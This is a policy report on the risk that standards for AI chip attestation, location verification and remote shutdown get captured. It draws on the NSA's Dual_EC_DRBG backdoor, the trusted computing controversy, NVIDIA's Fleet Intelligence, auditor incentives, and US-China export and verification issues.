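
Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers create them with random-number generators. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also advises NIST on cryptography.

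Dual_EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, it calculates a new secret state and an output:

new state = x(old state × P)

output = x(new state × Q), without the first 16 bits

Here x() means the first coordinate of a point. An outsider who sees the output cannot normally work back to the state. But whoever chose the points might have arranged that P = d × Q and kept the number d secret. That person could reconstruct the point behind an output and multiply it by d:

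d × (new state × Q) = new state × P

The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state, which is enough to predict all its later outputs. The 16 missing bits add little protection because they leave only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

The NSA supplied P and Q. Researchers noticed the possible back door in 2005, before NIST published the standard, and in 2006 others showed that the output was not quite random. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2014) reviewed the affair in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, which includes individual reports by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, wrote that either problem should have led NIST to remove the algorithm, but NIST deferred to the NSA both times. The bias could have alerted NIST to a simple repair, discarding more bits, which would also have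 closed the back door.

NIST added instructions for generating other points, but it still recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to get NIST's validation. NIST's staff later explained that they had thought a back door unlikely and that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm. They should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have a back door, rather than whether it had one. At the time, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves.

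Two researchers described the weakness publicly in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. In September 2013, the press reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it dropped the algorithm from its revised draft. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) reports that NIST cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door, though nobody has publicly produced the secret number.

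Most users had alternatives to Dual_EC. NIST had validated 401 implementations, of which 66 included Dual_EC and only six relied on it exclusively, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). But counting products may understate the exposure, because some versions of a software library from the security company RSA used Dual_EC by default.

NIST (2014) acknowledged that the concerns also prompted it to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where appropriate and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST told the reviewers that it now required standards to credit all NSA contributions. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review.

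Excluding the NSA would also have meant losing useful advice. Felten credits the agency with strengthening a hash algorithm and parts of DES, an earlier encryption standard, although it also pushed for a shorter DES key, which made the encryption easier to break. A standards body without its own experts has little chance of telling helpful advice from harmful advice.

### The dispute over trusted computing

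Attestation was controversial two decades ago. In 1999, Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop what became the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the work in 2003. The alliance's members were companies, so PC owners had no vote on a chip that would go in their own machines.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies. A company could release files only to computers that attested to running approved software. For example, a word processor could encrypt documents so that competing programs could not open them, which would make it expensive for customers to switch. Supporters answered that owners could turn off the trusted-computing chip,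 but Anderson replied that those who did might lose access to the files and services that depended on it.

The TPM's designers responded partly by letting owners decide whether to activate the chip and letting them later erase the keys that protected data. They also addressed tracking. Each TPM has a permanent key, and if it signed every attestation with that key, websites could recognize the same computer everywhere. The early design let the TPM use temporary keys, certified by a service that checked the permanent one, but that service could still link a computer's temporary keys to each other. Version 1.2 of the TPM added direct anonymous attestation, a cryptographic method that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

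These features limited what a service could learn about a computer, but the service could still turn away anyone who refused to attest. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a stronger remedy called "owner override", which would have let owners choose what their computers reported so that a service could not use attestation to exclude competing software. TCG did not adopt it. Owner override would make attestation useless to an inspector, because a data-center operator could report approved firmware while running something else.

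Contrary to Anderson's prediction, mainstream word processors do not use the TPM to lock out competitors. It is unclear how much the owner controls helped prevent this, because public criticism and weak demand may also have discouraged companies from trying.

### What limited the damage

Openness alone did not stop steel companies from packing the NFPA vote or NIST from standardizing Dual_EC, a weak random-number generator. The steel companies won because NFPA's membership was open. Outside researchers could examine Dual_EC and found the problem early, but they could not make NIST act on it.

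Legal liability had more effect. It gave ASME a reason to check its volunteers' work and made packing a vote a financial risk. But antitrust law mainly protects competition, so it helps most when a company can show that it lost business, as Hydrolevel and Indian Head could. Users of a weak random-number generator had no comparable claim, and the Rambus case failed even though a government agency brought it.

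Independent review worked better than internal review. ASME's internal investigation missed James's role, while NIST's outside reviewers questioned the staff, examined documents and published their criticisms under their own names. But all these remedies were slow. The Supreme Court ruled 11 years after the boiler letter and eight years after the vote on plastic conduit, and NIST dropped Dual_EC nine years after researchers first noticed the possible back door.

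### How commercial stakes slow agreement

Commercial interests can also slow a committee that nobody has captured. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured this slowdown at the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a major business.

Simcoe starts with a model in which each committee member sponsors a competing proposal and everyone must agree on one. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve over time. Delay becomes excessive when the winner gains a private advantage, such as a head start on products, and cannot easily compensate the losers, for example with a technical compromise or a promise to license patents on generous terms.

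To test the model, Simcoe measured each committee's "suit-to-beard" ratio, the study's term for the share of participants who came from the private sector. A general backlog, rather than commercial conflict, could have slowed publication over time, so Simcoe's control group was documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. These go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. Simcoe compared how the time to publication changed for the two kinds of document as committees became more commercial.

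Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. The effect was larger for standards closer to the applications people use, where the technology was changing faster.

The control group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The estimate still depends on the assumption that nothing besides commercial conflict slowed standards more than it slowed the other documents. It also covers only one organization, more than 20 years ago. Delay does not necessarily indicate capture, since the extra months may give a minority time to object.

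Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. An AI safety institute could face the same difficulty, because it would have no patents to license and no products to adapt in exchange for a company's support.

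## Who could capture AI hardware standards, and what would limit them?

There is no known case of anyone capturing an AI hardware standard. Most of the specifications are only a few years old and voluntary, so nobody has had much to gain from capturing them. That would change if a law or a large buyer made one compulsory. For now, the evidence comes mainly from the wording of the rules and from how companies and governments have acted in related disputes.

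### Weak rules and rules that favor insiders

Large chipmakers and cloud companies can weaken a requirement while drafting it, before any vote. Some of OCP's security work takes place in semi-private groups, which may settle what a device "must" do before outsiders see the text. S.O.L.I.D., OCP's list of device requirements, makes the public log of firmware signatures optional and is vague about whether accelerators must encrypt the memory that holds model weights. Neither gap proves that a company pushed for weaker text, since cloud companies may not have needed stronger requirements.

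The Open Compute Project tells participants not to use it "as a platform for personal or commercial interests". This is hard to enforce in a group whose members are mostly companies. Those companies also know best what their chips can do. NVIDIA's trade association publicly called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but according to one congressman, NVIDIA's own staff said privately that they could do it. A safety institute would need its own chip engineers to challenge a claim of infeasibility in a committee.

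A requirement could also shut out competitors. S.O.L.I.D. calls Caliptra "preferable" as the root of trust in some products, and Caliptra's four founders control its design and trademark. If OCP made Caliptra mandatory, other chipmakers would have to include a component whose design their competitors control. OCP could avoid this by requiring specific security properties and accepting any root of trust that has them.

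The large companies do not all want the same things, which offers some protection against capture. Cloud companies want chipmakers to reveal more about their firmware, and AMD has no reason to accept a rule that only NVIDIA can meet. But their rivalry helps little when they share an interest, and none of them gains much from letting outsiders inspect a data center. Still, a committee without these companies might write requirements that nobody could build.

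### Control of keys and verdicts

A single vendor could become a gatekeeper if its chips had to pass a check that only it could perform. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that some foreign customers will have to use, comes close to this. NVIDIA says the tool checks each GPU through the company's own attestation service, using reference manifests. The location estimate also depends on NVIDIA, which operates the servers the GPUs communicate with, according to TechInformed, which cites Reuters. NVIDIA also certifies the keys in its chips. The tool relies partly on open-source software, but this does not give customers control over NVIDIA's service.

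A company in this position could stop publishing reference values for older chips. Those chips would then fail the check and lose resale value. It could also refuse to approve servers that contain a competitor's network cards. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has done either, but its customers depend on its choices. NVIDIA planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. If a regulator required location checks on every GPU, owners of older GPUs would need NVIDIA to support the feature on those chips.

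Verifiers have to depend on the manufacturer for keys and reference values, but someone else can decide whether a given machine passes. A standard could require manufacturers to publish certificates and reference values in a common format for as long as the chips are likely to stay in use. Anyone could then run a verifier, as the IETF's attestation architecture already allows.

Having several verifiers check the same evidence would expose a faulty or dishonest verifier, but it would not catch a false reference value from the manufacturer.

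### Surveillance and remote shutdown

A government that wanted to misuse a verification feature would probably do it through software updates. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the FlexHEG guarantee processor, suggests that chips could stop working unless their owners regularly installed an update, for example every three months. The processor could also require a valid licence for computations of a certain size. Whoever signed the updates could therefore shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

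Petrie and colleagues would require a minimum number of independent parties to sign each update. If the minimum were five of seven, five signers would have to agree to add a surveillance feature, but any three could block an urgent security fix. If those three held out for more than three months, the chips would stop working.

As a fallback for this situation, the design could always let owners return to a permanently approved version of the firmware whose only rule would limit how many chips can work together. Small users could then keep running, but a company training a frontier model would still lose the large cluster it needs, so the signers would keep considerable power over the biggest developers.

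The report also rules out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. Owners could compile the updates from public source code and run the chips without an internet connection. Petrie and colleagues add that a determined government could get much the same control more simply, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers.

That is true, but such an order depends on employees who might refuse, leak it to the press or challenge it in court. Firmware that automatically enforces a rule removes many of those obstacles. Petrie and colleagues therefore want governments to set clear legal limits on the rules, possibly in their constitutions.

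NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* warns about the same danger and cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to obtain the keys, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it. The comparison fits a hidden shutdown command better than it fits attestation, which gives nobody control of a chip.

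In the same post, NVIDIA defended optional software that customers control. NVIDIA described Fleet Intelligence as "opt-in" and "customer-installed" about a year before deciding to make it compulsory for some foreign customers, which shows how quickly an optional feature can become a condition of supply. The original service covered power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and errors as well as location. If the compulsory version reports all of this, anyone with access to the data could tell how busy each site is. The tool has no known ability to turn off a GPU.

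### Auditors whom vendors pay

Under OCP's S.A.F.E. program, chipmakers choose and pay their own reviewers. Some companies that need a review to get Microsoft's signature on their startup software may care more about the signature than about finding flaws, and so prefer a quick, friendly reviewer. There is no public evidence that reviewers have become lenient, but leniency would be hard to notice because the detailed reports usually stay private.

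Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Firmware reviews require more judgment than pollution readings, but firmware reviewers have similar incentives to the auditors.

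OCP could adopt the same arrangement. Vendors would pay into a common fund, OCP would assign the reviewers, and a second firm would repeat a few reviews without warning. Repeating one review in 20 would add about 5% to the total cost.

S.A.F.E. already has some protection against lenient reviewers. OCP can remove a reviewer for poor work, and cloud companies have security engineers who can recognize a superficial report. The program also has no pass mark, so reviewers cannot sell a passing grade. Adding one would make the reviews easier for regulators to use in law, but it would also give vendors a stronger reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

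### Requirements only large companies can afford

Audits and certificates cost a small company much more per chip than a large one. The first audit of Caliptra's firmware took 30 person-days. If a startup's first S.A.F.E. review took as long and the startup released 12 firmware versions a year, the reviews would take 63 to 113 person-days in total, based on IOActive's estimate for repeat reviews. At an assumed $2,500 a day, they would cost about $160,000 to $280,000. That is $80 to $140 per chip if the startup sells 2,000 chips, compared with 8 to 14 cents for a large competitor that has the same review costs and sells 2 million. The real gap could be wider, since an accelerator has more firmware than Caliptra.

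Recent rules on exported chips also treat cloud companies unequally. The location requirement that NVIDIA announced in November applies to foreign neoclouds, which compete with hyperscalers to rent out GPUs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new US rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report the sales. The government cites the risk of smuggling, so the exemption is not evidence that American cloud companies captured the rule. They may still benefit from it, and a standard's largest sponsors might benefit similarly if governments used the standard to decide who gets a licence.

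Supporters of strict rules can answer that the largest risks come from the largest developers, so small ones could be exempt. Petrie and colleagues describe how hardware could enforce such an exemption. A group of chips would jointly determine which chips belonged to their cluster and confirm that its total speed was below a threshold. They could then work together freely but send data outside the cluster only slowly.

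If the threshold were 200 GPUs of the kind in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, a cluster of that size would need about 10 years at 40% utilization to perform 10^26 operations. Ten such clusters could finish in one year if they could exchange data quickly, which is why the limit on outside connections matters. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers could partly get around this limit with models made of several networks that rarely communicate. They would also set the threshold low, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

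This exemption would not work for weight security, because a small company that hosts a leading model has the same weights to lose as a large one. Government grants or shared secure facilities would make more sense than a weaker requirement.

### China's questions about the H20

Distrust between the United States and China makes these risks worse, because companies under one government's jurisdiction wrote most of the specifications. Fortune (2025) reported that on July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The H20 is a less powerful chip that NVIDIA sold in China to comply with US export limits. The regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

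The Chinese regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited US lawmakers' calls for location features in exported chips and asserted that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. China may also have wanted to encourage its companies to buy Chinese chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, but its denial can't settle the matter because China can't inspect the design.

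The dispute is a problem for anyone who hopes to use location checks in a treaty. American lawmakers want these checks to keep chips out of China. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust the same mechanism, run by the same company, as a neutral way for the two countries to inspect each other.

### US rules on working with listed companies

American engineers can discuss standards with Chinese companies, within limits. The US Entity List names foreign organizations that cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the list in May 2019, many US companies stopped sharing information in standards meetings because they feared breaking the law. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

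The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, relaxed the rules in stages. In 2020 it let US companies share some technology with Huawei in standards work. In 2022 it extended this to many other listed companies, but left out more than 400 that it had listed under different provisions. The July 2024 rule covers them too. A company can now share technology or software without a licence if it meets three conditions:

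- The release is for developing, maintaining or applying a standard, which includes testing whether products conform.
- The technology is low-level, or is for certain cryptographic functions.
- The standard is public, or the participants intend to publish it.

The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains these conditions for open-source developers. A standards body may charge for membership, as long as any interested member of the public can pay and join.

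The bureau concluded that losing American influence over standards would threaten security much more than the limited release of low-level technology would. One organization had also warned the bureau that if listed companies were shut out and wrote competing standards, they might not disclose security flaws they found.

The exemption would probably cover a discussion of how a chip signs its measurements. The United States controls detailed designs for advanced accelerators more strictly, so the exemption would not cover them. It applies only to technology and software, so a US company could not use it to send an advanced GPU to China for testing.

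A separate rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It is on hold until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). If it takes effect, US companies that want to share anything outside the exemption will have to check who owns the other participants.

### Chinese companies in OCP and a parallel committee

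Chinese companies have taken part in OCP for years. Baidu worked with Facebook and Microsoft on OCP's specification for accelerator modules, and the server maker Inspur has contributed designs. The United States added Inspur to the Entity List in March 2023. OCP's rules provide for national communities and for participation regardless of national origin, but no Chinese company had a seat on the Steering Committee in September 2025.

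China also has its own standards body, the Open Data Center Committee. It grew out of Project Scorpio, a server rack design that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent began developing in 2011. The three companies were among the committee's founders in 2014, along with China's large telecom operators and a state research institute. If OCP adopted an attestation rule that Chinese companies distrusted, the committee could write a different one for data centers in China.

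Separate standards can later converge. China developed its own counterpart to the TPM security chip that used Chinese encryption algorithms. TCG then designed TPM 2.0 to support several sets of algorithms, including the Chinese ones. Manufacturers could use the same commands and message formats while each country kept the cryptography it trusted.

### Could one specification serve both countries?

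A specification written mainly by US companies could probably supply the message formats for an agreement between the US and China, because Chinese engineers can read the published text, test it and build their own version. SPDM is already an international standard. It is harder to establish trust in the chips and keys used to produce the messages.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that they contain no back doors. For advanced US chips, the auditors would need design details that the standards exemption does not cover. The US government would have to license the release of those details, and NVIDIA would have to accept that Chinese engineers might learn from them.

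The two countries could avoid some of this by using verification equipment outside the chip. The UN brief suggests tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors, which could be added to existing sites but could not show what a chip computed. It also suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. These would work for sensitive tests and for rerunning parts of declared jobs, but not for either country's entire AI industry.

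The countries would also have to share control of updates. Suppose three of the seven signers were American, three were Chinese and one was neutral. With a threshold of five signatures, every update would need at least one American and one Chinese signature. With a threshold of four, either country could impose an update on the other if the neutral signer agreed. The higher threshold is safer, but it would let either country block all updates, so they would have to agree in advance on what the chips do during a deadlock.

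Experts disagree about whether hardware could support verification between rival states. According to the UN brief, the most optimistic expect such hardware to be in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely heavily on inspections and external measurements, and use the attestation formats as a supplement.

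### Safeguards that already exist

OCP, ASHRAE and the attestation bodies each have some protection against capture:

| Safeguard | OCP | ASHRAE | Attestation bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Caliptra's circuits and firmware are public | Not applicable to its cooling standards | TCG, DMTF and the IETF publish drafts, but PCI-SIG restricts some to members |
| Several independent verifiers | Operators may use an outside verifier | Local inspectors check buildings | The IETF's architecture lets anyone run a verifier |
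| Owner-controlled policy | Operators decide which devices to accept | Not applicable | PC owners can turn off a TPM |
| Balance rules | Limits for each company | Limits for each interest group | TCG, DMTF and PCI-SIG give votes to members; the IETF has no formal votes |
| Published dissent | No duty to answer objectors | Written answers, and voters see unresolved objections | IETF discussions are public |
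| Funded public-interest seats | None on the Steering Committee | Public interest groups may hold seats | TCG offers some groups free participation without a vote |
| Outside audits | S.A.F.E. reviews of products | ANSI accredits its procedures | The protocols do not require them |
| Expiry dates | Reviewers must renew their approval | Emergency amendments lapse after two years | IETF drafts expire, but finished documents do not |

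ASHRAE has the strongest procedural safeguards of the three bodies, but its scope excludes most of the AI security and verification features. OCP could easily copy some of those safeguards. For example, it could require each specification to include a list of objections and the authors' answers, so that a regulator deciding whether to adopt the text would know what critics had said. It could also limit how many seats chipmakers or cloud companies may hold as a group.

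Funding public-interest members would cost more. Voting in both OCP's committee elections and every TCG work group would cost $40,000 a year in fees, and an experienced chip engineer's salary would be several times that. Without such an engineer, a public-interest member could do little to counter dubious claims about feasibility. A government or charity would have to pay, since the companies on a committee have little reason to fund their critics.

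Owner-controlled policy is the hardest safeguard to apply. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra has supported "owner authorization" since its first version, which lets a machine's owner help decide what firmware it runs. This protects customers from vendors and governments, but an operator with full control of the policy could ignore an inspector's verdict. A workable compromise would let owners see every report and refuse to send it, but would show the inspector any refusal.

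Expiry dates are most useful for features that a government might abuse. A location rule could lapse after three years unless legislators renewed it, so its supporters would have to show that it had caught smugglers. A treaty would need more stability, because an expiry date would give each country a convenient moment to leave.

### The cost of having no standard

If no standard appears, each vendor will set its own terms, as NVIDIA has done with Fleet Intelligence. An OCP specification could still favor NVIDIA and its largest customers, but AMD and the cloud companies would have a chance to change it. Competitors could also use it without paying its contributors. Even a flawed standard for location checks might therefore be better than the current arrangement.

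Separate systems also take more work to check. If four governments wanted evidence from five chipmakers, they might need 20 separate arrangements. With a common format, each government and chipmaker would need only one implementation, or nine in total. Small chipmakers would benefit most, because they could not expect a regulator to write special software for them.

A captured standard can do more harm than having no standard if it gives buyers false confidence. NIST's approval helped get a suspect random-number generator into commercial products. If a law accepted a weak standard for securing model weights as sufficient, AI companies would have less reason to do more. Regulators can reduce this risk by stating the protection they want and keeping the power to drop a specification that fails to provide it.

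Delay makes most sense for remote shutdown. A common shutdown mechanism would let whoever controlled it stop chips from many manufacturers at once, which signed measurements would not allow. Standards bodies could therefore finish the reporting formats first and leave shutdown until governments had agreed on legal limits and shared control of updates. But avoiding a common mechanism would not fully protect chip owners, because NVIDIA supplies so many AI chips that a government could reach much of the world's AI computing through that company alone.
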